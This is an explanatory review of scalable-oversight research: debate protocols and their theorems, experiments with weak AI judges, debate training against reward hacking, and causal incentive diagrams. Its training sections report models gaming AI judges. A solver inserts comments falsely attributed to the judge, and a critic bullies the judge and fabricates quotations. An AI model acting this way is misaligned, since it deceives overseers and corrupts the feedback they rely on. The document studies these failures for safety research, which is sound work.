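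Theorem 5.1 covers any question that a step-by-step procedure, with calls to human judgment, can answer in T steps using S units of memory. It gives these bounds, where O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of":

- The honest debater does O(T log T) work.
- The judge does O(S log T) work.
- The judge asks people O(1) questions, a fixed number that doesn't grow with T.

The protocol resembles the one for counting primes. Alice states what the computer's memory contained halfway through the procedure, and Bob says whether the first or the second half went wrong. They keep halving until a single step is left for the judge to check. A procedure of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. Unlike in the 2018 version, Bob can find the faulty half by running the million-step procedure himself, which is no harder than answering the question.

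The paper uses contracts as an example of work that needs this kind of supervision. A misplaced comma in a contract can cost millions, so each passage has to be right, but a company can't pay lawyers to read an entire contract for every training example. In a simpler protocol, used to prove the paper's Theorem 5.3, Alice writes out the contract and every step of the reasoning behind it. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. A human judge reads only that step, and Alice wins if it is right. If Alice has made a mistake, an honest Bob will find it and win, so her best strategy is to make none. The judge must be able to look up one part of the record without reading the rest, and the judge's work no longer depends on how much memory the procedure uses.

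People don't always agree, so another theorem in the paper allows for random variation in human judgment. Suppose the task is to review the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves out a study because she thinks it has a clear flaw. She must also predict what share of people would agree, say three quarters. If Bob challenges her, the judge asks a sample of people and checks whether her prediction was close. The honest side wins with a probability of at least 60%, and taking the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would raise that to about 98%.

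This version also requires that small shifts in people's opinions not change the final answer too much. If changing every human response rate by one percentage point can change the probability of the final answer by up to K points, the number of human judgments needed grows with K². For a fixed K, that number doesn't grow with the length of the task, but with the constants printed in the protocol, settling one disputed step would take around 20 million samples of human opinion even at K = 1. Tighter mathematics could presumably reduce that.

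### The length of a human argument

Shah and colleagues acknowledge a more basic shortcoming. The honest debater's work is polynomial in the length of an argument that a human could judge, but the team wanted it to be efficient relative to the argument that the AI itself would need. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a forum post that accompanied the research, explains why the two lengths may differ enormously. An AI can learn shortcuts from a vast amount of training data, and justifying one shortcut to a person might mean going through much of that data.

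Suppose an AI solves a problem in 10,000 steps, and each step would take another 10,000 to explain to a human. The full explanation has 100 million steps, and doubly-efficient debate requires the honest debater to produce all of them. Alice would have far less to write if she gave only her own 10,000 steps, let Bob choose one, and then explained that one, for a total of 20,000 steps. But Bob may not be able to tell which step is wrong, and then Alice can use an obfuscated argument. The 2023 protocol avoids obfuscation only because Alice has to write out everything in steps that a human can judge, so Bob can check them one by one.

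The post discusses a possible repair in which Bob makes up a similar problem to which he secretly knows the answer, for example by multiplying two primes, and gives it to a fresh copy of Alice. If she claimed that this number had no factors either, he could prove her wrong. This works only if Bob can make problems that look just like the real ones and have a hidden solution, and the post gives examples from cryptography where that is impossible. In August 2024 Shah and colleagues wrote that they hoped other work in progress would close the gap.

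### Prover-estimator debate

That hope led to a new protocol, which Brown-Cohen and Irving announced in *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the Alignment Forum in June 2025. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the mathematics. Bob no longer has to find the mistake, only to say how likely each part of the argument is to contain it.

Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each one, and these must be consistent with his estimate for the original claim. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a human can judge. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if he was wrong in the direction she named, and loses points if he was wrong in the other direction.

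Suppose Alice offers four subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true and her overall claim a 0% chance. Alice picks one at random, says that 75% is too low, and a human checks it. Three times out of four the subclaim is true and she gains 0.25. Otherwise it is false and she loses 0.75. On average she gains

¾ × 0.25 − ¼ × 0.75 = 0.

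Saying "too high" also gives her zero on average. To do better than zero, she would have to know something about where the mistake is, and her argument was designed so that nobody does.

The soundness half of the theorem generalizes this example. For any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can produce probabilities that she can't distinguish from the truth, with computing power comparable to hers. A dishonest Alice therefore can't do well on average, however obscure her argument. An honest Alice can win under two further assumptions:

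- **Provability.** The AI can correctly answer every subquestion that appears in its argument.
- **Stability.** Small errors about the subclaims don't have large effects on the conclusion. If each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a small number.

Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of them do. Overturning two of the eight at random removes the majority. Each positive study then has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion always fails, so ρ = 4. A proof with 12 necessary steps is more fragile. If one random step is wrong, each step has only a 1 in 12 chance of being the wrong one, but the conclusion still always fails, so ρ = 12.

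The difference compounds with every level of subclaims, because training needs a number of debates proportional to ρᵈ to get a useful signal, where d is the number of levels. With five levels, that is about 1,000 debates for the argument from studies and 250,000 for the proof, up to a constant factor. When an argument is unstable, an honest Alice may lose even though both AIs know she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this an error on the side of safety, since the protocol can't separate true arguments of this kind from false ones. They suggest leaving mathematical proofs to computer checking and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

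The theorem is further from practice than "comparable computing power" may suggest. The bound on Bob's size includes a factor of 2 to the power of 3q, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about 69 billion for twelve, so Alice can use only a few subclaims at a time. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him using the true answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find him some other way. The guarantee also applies only on average, because the scores reward Alice for being right across many questions, and the judge may still be wrong about any one of them.

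The 2025 version of the main theorem also contained an error in the definition of stability. Three additional authors found and corrected it, and the corrected paper is dated July 2026. Shah and Farquhar say that the protocol "makes progress on obfuscated arguments", which is a fair description. The protocol removes the dishonest side's advantage, but the honest side can use it only for stable arguments.

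*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists obfuscated arguments as one of several gaps, so even a full solution to that problem would leave work to do. Debate would also need good human input and some guarantee that training explores enough strategies to find the honest one.

### Fewer questions, or only one AI

Two papers from 2026 address how much human effort debate needs and whether it needs two AIs. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits the judge has to read, including those in the question and the debaters' statements. For every problem that debate can efficiently decide, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

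Alice writes out the result of every elementary operation in a calculation, and Bob gives the location of one he says is wrong. The judge reads the location, then Alice's result for that operation and its two inputs. If the calculation has m operations, this takes log₂ m + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million operations and 43 for a trillion. The judge can't do much better, because each bit they read lets them choose between two places to look next, so k bits let them reach at most about 2ᵏ places. If any bit of a million-bit question might change the answer, the judge must read about 20 bits.

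The result suggests that human time is a minor obstacle, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, as the 2018 work did. The paper lists debaters with limited computing power and questions of human values as open problems. The number of bits is also a poor measure of human effort when the last step is a hard question about a contract.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate relies on two equally capable AIs, one of them truthful. The theorems don't quite assume this. They show that honesty is a winning strategy, and the 2023 protocol works even when the dishonest AI is much stronger. But training might not find the honest strategy, and two dishonest AIs could leave the judge with no basis for a decision.

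Chen and colleagues have a single AI prove its answer to the judge. This can work for tasks that rely on human judgment if the result would stay the same with a small fraction of the judgments wrong. If an AI has to falsify at least 1% of them to change the result, 300 random checks will catch it about 95% of the time. The method can't work when the result depends on every one of a million judgments being right, because the judge would have to check them all. The full protocol is more complicated, since the AI also has to prove that it asked the right questions.

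Another of their protocols needs only one query, but it works for sources of information with a simple algebraic structure, which a database can be given but human judgment probably can't. The assumption about wrong judgments is closely related to stability, so both prover-estimator debate and the single-AI protocol suit conclusions with plenty of independent support and have trouble with long arguments that depend on every step.

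### Whether the judge has the necessary concepts

All these protocols end with a question that a human can answer. In the forum discussion of the 2024 post, a reader doubted that such a question always exists. Their example was an inventor who shows your boss a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. You say that perpetual motion machines are impossible, but your boss has never heard of the idea. The inventor then plugs in a device, and the box does produce a little electricity, which your boss finds very convincing.

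Shah replied that you could break your claim down until you reached a prediction about a particular experiment, which your boss could run. You could also question the inventor in other contexts, where they would admit that such machines are impossible. The reader answered that no practical number of experiments supports so general a conclusion without abstractions such as energy and entropy. A judge without these abstractions would have to consider every possible machine separately.

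Shah thought this missed the purpose of debate, which is to supervise claims without requiring the judge to understand all of them. A debater might support the conservation of energy by claiming that scientists have tested it many times, that the results mostly confirm it, and that experts overwhelmingly accept it. The inventor has to dispute one of these claims, and the judge can then ignore the rest. Shah admitted that the debate would be longer and harder to picture if appeals to experts weren't allowed. Such appeals may well be unavailable with superhuman AI, which could know things that no human expert has accepted.

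The reader then asked what happens if the judge wants to know what energy is and nobody can explain it. Shah did not expect a gap that wide, given unlimited time and explanation. He also wanted to keep the gap small by having each aligned system help supervise a slightly more capable one. The reader thought such gaps already exist between people. Shah replied that human disagreements are a poor comparison, because people never get anything like unlimited explanation.

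This reply may rescue debate in principle, but it makes the efficiency problem worse. A year-long explanation is a very long human argument, and the 2023 protocol would require the honest debater to write out all of it. Prover-estimator debate might do better here, because the evidence for conservation of energy comes from many independent tests and so is fairly stable. It would help less with an idea if the judge couldn't understand any piece of it.

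Shah agreed more readily with another of the reader's points. An AI may have a well-founded sense that something is unlikely without being able to say why, so an AI that has to argue its case is weaker than one that can act on what it knows. He said the theory group was thinking about how to deal with this.

They did not settle whether the gap can be kept small. Another participant suggested weakening a strong model by adding controlled amounts of noise to its activations, so that developers could create as many intermediate judges as they liked. The first reader doubted this would help, because parts of a model can change abruptly even when its overall ability rises smoothly.

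## Experiments with debate, from weak judges to training

How well a real judge follows a real argument is an empirical question. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested it in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using language models in every role. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself each served as judge. The experiment covered nine tasks with 128 questions each and took about 5 million model calls. The team, which included Shah, did not train any model to debate or judge, so the results show only how well existing models debate and judge when prompted.

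### Information gaps and skill gaps

A judge can be weaker than a debater because it lacks information, such as a document that only the debaters have read, or because it lacks skill, such as the ability to follow a proof. Most earlier experiments used an information gap, which is easy to create by hiding a story from the judge and letting the debaters quote from it. Kenton and colleagues expect superhuman AI to differ from people in skill as well, and quotations don't help a judge who can't follow the reasoning.

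Three of the nine tasks had an information gap. Only the debaters saw the article, but the judge had a tool that checked whether each passage they quoted appeared in it. Five tasks had only a skill gap, with questions on mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions. One set of very hard science questions appeared in both groups. In the information-gap version, the debaters also had an expert's explanation of the answer. The ninth task used college-level questions with pictures, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process, so the judge was as capable as the debaters.

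Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The team compared six protocols.

| Protocol | What the judge has to go on |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | The question and the two options |
| Direct answer with article | The same, plus the full article (information-gap tasks only) |
| Consultancy | One AI argues for an answer that the researchers assign, which is wrong half the time, and the judge questions it |
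| Open consultancy | One AI argues for the answer it would give itself |
| Debate | Two AIs argue for opposite answers |
| Open debate | One AI argues for the answer it would give itself, and another for the opposite answer |

The debates ran for three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn, and the judge didn't see the debaters' private reasoning. The next table compares debate with the judge answering directly, without the article.

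| Judge | Information gap | Skill gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Debate worse |

On the information-gap tasks, every judge did best when it could read the article. On the picture questions, the difference between debate and direct answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

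Kenton and colleagues think GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges for studying the skill gap. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Of the two informative judges, one gained slightly and the other didn't clearly gain. That gain is weak evidence, because four independent tests at the 5% level have about a 19% chance of at least one false positive.

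### Why consultancy is easy to beat

The paper's first finding is that debate beat consultancy on every task. The difference on the picture questions is significant according to the main text but not according to an appendix. Consultancy is meant to imitate the worst case of human feedback, in which raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, so the researchers had the consultant argue once for each answer.

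This puts the judge at a disadvantage. Suppose it accepts the consultant's answer a fraction f of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. Its accuracy is then

½ × f + ½ × (1 − f) = ½.

A judge that always believes the consultant scores 50%, even if it would have scored 70% by itself. In a debate, a judge that finds both sides equally convincing can still fall back on its own opinion. Beating consultancy may therefore only show that hearing both sides lowers a judge's accuracy less than hearing one side chosen by a coin flip. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason.

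Open consultancy is harder for debate to beat because a judge can do well by always accepting Gemini 1.5 Pro's answer, which was right for 88% of the questions with an information gap, 84% of those with a skill gap and 71% of those with pictures. Open debate led to lower accuracy than open consultancy on the information-gap tasks. On the other tasks, accuracy was about equal for the strongest judge and lower with debate for the weaker ones.

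Open debate did make judges much better at noticing when the stronger model was wrong. This matters for training. If a model got 84 of 100 questions right, a judge that accepted every answer would be 84% accurate, but it would give right and wrong answers the same reward, so the model would learn nothing from it. A judge that accepted 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones would be only about 75% accurate, but right answers would earn more on average, so training would push the model toward them.

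### The paper's emphasis and the post's

Kenton and colleagues summarize their results as "weakly promising signs for debate". A month or so later, Shah and colleagues described the same experiment in the post by listing three disappointments and left out the win over consultancy:

- Where the judge lacked information, theory suggests that debate should be about as good as giving it the full text, or better. It was significantly worse.
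- Where the judge had the same information, weak judges did no better with debates than without them.
- There was only limited evidence that stronger debaters make judges much more accurate.

The post is the better guide to what the experiment means for oversight. The paper also concedes the main point. It says that strong evidence for debate would require debate to clearly beat direct answers or match reading the article, and that the results showed neither. The second disappointment omits GPT-3.5's small gain, but that gain may well have been luck.

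The third matters most in the long run. Debate is supposed to let supervision improve as AI does, so better debaters should bring the judge closer to the truth. The team had five debaters of different strengths argue against each other and rated them with Elo, the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. On the information-gap tasks, debaters with higher ratings made the judge more accurate. On the skill-gap tasks, the debaters' ratings were closer together, and the judge's accuracy varied less. Arguing for the right answer was generally easier, which debate needs, but this advantage didn't clearly grow with the debaters' skill. An earlier study of a single reading task had found stronger effects.

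Judges did no better after three rounds of debate than after one, or when each debater submitted the most persuasive of four drafts. Picking the best of several drafts is an easy way to approximate training a debater, so the team called this result a mildly negative sign. Asking judges to reason step by step before answering made no difference or made them worse, perhaps because they paid more attention to their own reasoning than to the debaters' better arguments.

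### The judges as the weak point

Shah and colleagues thought the models were bad at judging debates, since "the actual debater arguments seem quite good". They were already working on training AI judges to behave more like human ones. They then planned to train the debaters through debate and check whether this closed the gaps.

The best evidence for this diagnosis in the 2024 paper is a review of 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro judged wrongly. Twelve were logic puzzles. In 11 of them the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions, and their causes of failure were more varied. Six had ambiguous questions, two failed because the honest side argued badly, and one needed outside facts. The judge was at fault in the other three, once for a logical error and twice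 for inattention. In total, the judge was at fault in 14 of the 24 debates, most of them puzzles that need careful reasoning.

Kenton and colleagues suggest this may be because weighing two opposed arguments is an unfamiliar task for models, which developers train and test mainly on answering questions directly. If so, some training as a judge could help.

In the forum discussion, a reader who wanted to repeat the experiment raised another possible explanation for the lack of gains. If the test questions had leaked into the models' training data, the judges would already know many answers and have little use for a debate. A team member replied that the team probably hadn't checked this in depth, but that it couldn't be the main cause. No method came close to 100%, so the models hadn't memorized all the questions, and debate should have helped with the rest. He suspected the wording of the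 prompts mattered more.

This answers the strong version of the objection but not a weaker one. If a judge has memorized half the questions, a 6-point gain on the other half averages out to a 3-point gain overall, which an experiment of this size could easily fail to detect.

The suspicion about prompts was a good one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a similar experiment with much newer models. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The baseline was open consultancy, which avoids the coin flip. The judges' scores were macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

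| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

For the larger Qwen pair, changing the prompt halved the gain, so a single experiment with one set of prompts, like the one in 2024, could easily understate or overstate how much debate helps.

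Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also did much less checking once a critic was involved, and summarized its objections as if they were testimony. This supports the 2024 diagnosis but adds that even a careful judge gains nothing from a critic that knows no more than it does. With only five pairs, two of which failed on both counts, the experiment can't show which condition matters more. An earlier forum post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, described the pattern more simply, as a level of ability that the judge must reach before debate helps.

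### Training by debate

Both experiments used debate only to judge answers. Debate is meant to be used in training, where a model can adapt to the judge over thousands of rounds. The team published its first results on debate training in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge replaces human raters.

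AI judges are attractive because many tasks have no answer key, and some take an AI agent millions of tokens, far more than a person could read for every training example. But it may be easier for the model in training to learn to fool the judge than to do the task. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) argues that this problem is structural when a model trains on its own verdicts, because those verdicts don't reliably track whether an answer is correct.

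The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticized the solution. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed the same throughout. The judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. Alice started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

For each solution, the judge gave eight separate verdicts on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favor, and Bob's was the share against her. Bob's critiques were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and he lost points for exceeding the limit. The team used the true answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run, where it trained on them directly.

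To detect reward hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0.

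Suppose that 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.58. Later in training, Alice is no better at mathematics but much more persuasive, and the judge accepts 74 right answers and 23 wrong ones. The acceptance rate has risen from 80% to 97%, raising Alice's reward, but the MCC has dropped to 0.17.

Something like this happened when Alice trained without Bob. Her reward kept rising while the judge got worse, and her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert comments falsely attributed to the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

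With Bob in the game, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and Alice's accuracy leveled off near its peak.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% | 4 |
| True answers | 77.3% | 1 |

The run with true answers is a rough ceiling for what a judge could achieve. Before rounding, debate closed this share of the gap:

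(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

That number is uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single run. If the ceiling had been one point higher, debate would have closed 37% of the gap, and if it had been one point lower, 57%. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their reported 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak is overconfident, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

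The two-point gain at the peak matters less than whether accuracy stays near the peak afterwards. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so training that stays near its peak is much safer than training that has to stop at the right moment. However, debate also slowed learning, because the team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable and only about half of each batch trained Alice. Slower learning alone might delay reward hacking. The three runs without Bob differed only in their random seeds, so they can't separate this effect from Bob's.

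Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared pairs of solutions, Alice learned to fool it even faster. When she had to write in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell sharply. In another test, the team told Alice to give wrong answers on purpose. Training overrode the instruction, with or without Bob, and she eventually solved the problems about as well as usual. The team calls this a mild test, since an instruction in a prompt is much easier to train away than a goal the model has learned.

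The team also found that tricks for fooling the judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. A plausible reason is that the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while each problem calls for different mathematics. If so, a few training problems on which these tricks work could do a lot of harm.

### When the critic cheats

Bob also learned to manipulate the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate. Alice's accuracy collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post, which shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The paper calls this kind of hacking the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. The word limits prevented it, but they may keep Bob from explaining a subtle mistake properly.

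Even with a limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and declared Alice's solutions catastrophically flawed. One version of his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward depended on her losing, and late in training he rarely conceded. When the team weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words, he made up quotations from her solution. Giving Alice a rebuttal then raised her accuracy nearly to the level achieved with one critique and the normal judge, but a rebuttal didn't help when the judge was normal.

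Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very worried about Bob's dishonesty, because a deployed model would give only Alice's first answer, and Bob matters only for his effect on her. They compare him to a lawyer who has to make the strongest case whatever the facts are. This is reasonable as long as his attacks hurt wrong answers more than right ones. If he can win every debate, Alice gets no reward whether her answer is right or wrong, so she has no reason to be correct.

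Another research group got closer to that situation at about the same time, by training a Qwen model on easier mathematics with a small Llama model as judge. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language. In one version, it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final round, when nobody could reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solver's accuracy kept rising. The group thinks a better solution still improved the solver's chances, even though the solver would probably lose.

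One study found that debate reduces reward hacking, while the other found that hacking got worse during debate training. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the other group's starting model, which had already nearly mastered its problems, so the group had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. The results also conflict less than they seem to, because in both studies the solver improved and the critic learned to bully the judge. Google DeepMind's team controlled the bullying with strict word limits, which it had to find by trial and error. A harder task or a more inventive critic might need different limits.

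Results also differ on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training in 2026 by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting the ones that did best with the judge. In its main experiments on 28 problems, adding a critic made the chosen solutions more accurate overall and reduced hacking where it had occurred, but choosing stronger critiques made no measurable difference. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, however, critics that didn't learn alongside Alice were no better than having no critic. This may be because selection can only find tricks that a model already produces occasionally, while a solver that trains for thousands of steps can learn what a fixed critic always misses, so the critic has to keep learning too.

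### How the diagnosis has held up

The judge in the 2026 study was a publicly available model with no special training in judging debates. The team's 2024 plan was to train the judge first, but debate training evidently can help without that step. A side experiment suggests that the judge still limits how much debate training helps.

In that experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept Alice fixed and trained only Bob, using the true answers. When they rewarded him for correctly saying whether her answer was right, he learned reasonably well. When they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. So Bob could learn to recognize Alice's mistakes but had trouble convincing the judge of them. This fits the 2024 diagnosis, though the team doesn't know whether the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too random to learn from.

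The team's view of who should judge has changed too. In 2024 a forum reader asked how AI judges could learn from human ones once people can no longer judge well. Shah replied that AI judges were mainly a way to speed up research, and that the team imagined using people when aligning a real model. He thought AI judges could take over, but only after much more validation. Brown-Cohen and Kenton now expect each generation of AI to judge the training of the next, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results. That makes the quality of AI judges more important than it was under the original plan.

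If the weakness of AI judges is what limits debate, people should benefit more from the same debates. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in October in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. The debates were about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The study collected 507 human decisions in five experiments. In one, individuals answered the same question before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Consultancy didn't improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

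The improvement is encouraging, but the judges were still not very accurate. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct answers out of 92, which gives the final score a margin of error of about 10 points. Guessing would score 50%, so even after the debate the judges may have done little better than that. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight on the confident ones, scored higher, at 65.3%.

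The AI judges took two versions of the test. In one, they answered from their own knowledge. In the other, the researchers told them to start from a general belief about the topic, which was false in half the cases.

| Judge | Using its own knowledge | Starting from an assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
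| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

In the first version, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Debates that helped people mostly failed to help AI judges. This supports the 2024 diagnosis less strongly than it first seems to, because these models already answered most questions correctly and had little room to improve, while the people started below 50%.

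The second version is a fairer comparison because the AI judges also started near 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o then gained 10 and 7 points, both significant, while the other three hardly changed. Some AI judges can learn from a debate, though less than people did in this study. The researchers had asked the judges to keep to the assigned belief but to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, so a judge that didn't change its mind may have been following the first instruction.

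Human judges have weaknesses too. Shah and Farquhar report that in another of the team's studies, on checking facts in AI answers, evidence found by an AI helped human raters a lot. But when the raters also saw the AI's reasoning and confidence, they could come to trust it too much, and their accuracy fell.

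## Causal models of agents and their incentives

Debate is a way of deciding which outputs to reward, but a reward can also lead a system to influence things its designers would rather it left alone. Apart from its three bets, the team has worked for years on predicting these with causal diagrams.

### Diagrams, interventions and incentives

Take a recommender system that chooses which posts to show someone. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, represent it with a causal influence diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A simplified version has three arrows:

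- posts → opinion
- posts → clicks
- opinion → clicks

The choice of posts is the decision. Clicks are the utility, the quantity that training maximizes.

An intervention sets a variable from outside the model and removes the arrows leading into it. Suppose people who see many political posts have extreme opinions. The posts may have changed their opinions, or the system may pick political posts for people who were already extreme. A researcher who assigns posts at random rules out the second explanation, so any remaining difference in opinion comes from the posts.

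A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can change its utility by influencing that variable. The preprint *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives a rough test, which can be applied to a system that chooses posts to get clicks. The test is whether a user shown the usual posts would click differently if they held the opinion that different posts would have given them. If a moderate user clicks on 10% of ordinary posts and a polarized one on 12% of the same posts, the system has something to gain from polarizing people.

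Such an incentive is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the utility. A recommender, for example, can't have one for the weather, even if people click more on rainy days, because it can't affect the weather. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) restricts incentives to what an agent can affect because they are supposed to predict what it does. A path shows only that the incentive may exist, and whether it does depends on the numerical values in the model.

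Everitt and colleagues also define response incentives, which concern what affects the decision. In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades. Race affects which high school students attend, and the school affects their grades, so an accurate predictor with the school as an input will respond to race even if race is not an input. Removing the school from the inputs removes this incentive.

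### A test for agents

This analysis assumes that someone has already worked out which part of a system makes decisions and what it is trying to achieve. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed finding this out by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

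Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the wrong way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

The experimenter then changes the rules, and gives the mouse enough rounds to learn each new one.

| Rules | Chance of cheese if it goes right | If it goes left | Best choice |
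|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 30% | Right |
| Cheese on the left 90% of the time | 30% | 70% | Left |
| Mouse slips 75% of the time | 30% | 70% | Left |
| Cheese no longer depends on position | Same as left | Same as right | No reason to switch, however slippery the ice |

A mouse that switches sides in the second and third rows is an agent. In the last row, where its position has no effect on whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

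A thermostat fails the test because, if someone rewired a heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues treat most reinforcement learning in the same way, because the training process adapts to a different world but the finished policy is frozen and usually doesn't. This makes the test hard to apply to a deployed model. A language model can sometimes adapt when its prompt describes a change, but if it doesn't, it may only have misinterpreted the description.

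A person must choose the list of variables the algorithm uses. The experimenter must be able to measure each variable, set its value and change the rule that produces it. To check whether one variable affects another, the experimenter holds the rest fixed, varies the first and sees whether the second changes. The proof that this gives the right diagram also assumes that agents learn of every change, always respond in the best possible way, and never switch between equally good options without a reason.

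Mistakes in the list lead to wrong results. If the experimenter leaves out the cheese, the algorithm labels the mouse's position as the goal. Even with a full list, the algorithm identifies a person and a robot who share a goal as a single agent.

The method exposed a weakness in the team's earlier work. *Agent Incentives* proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The diagram had no path from changed opinions to the reward, so the design looked safe. But developers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people began to react differently to posts, the predicted clicks would change and so would the recommender's policy. By the new test, this means the recommender is influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. Kenton and colleagues, including Tom Everitt, who also co-wrote *Agent Incentives*, concluded that the diagrams are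 reliable only when the rules for everything except the decisions don't depend on one another.

### What a robust agent must have learned

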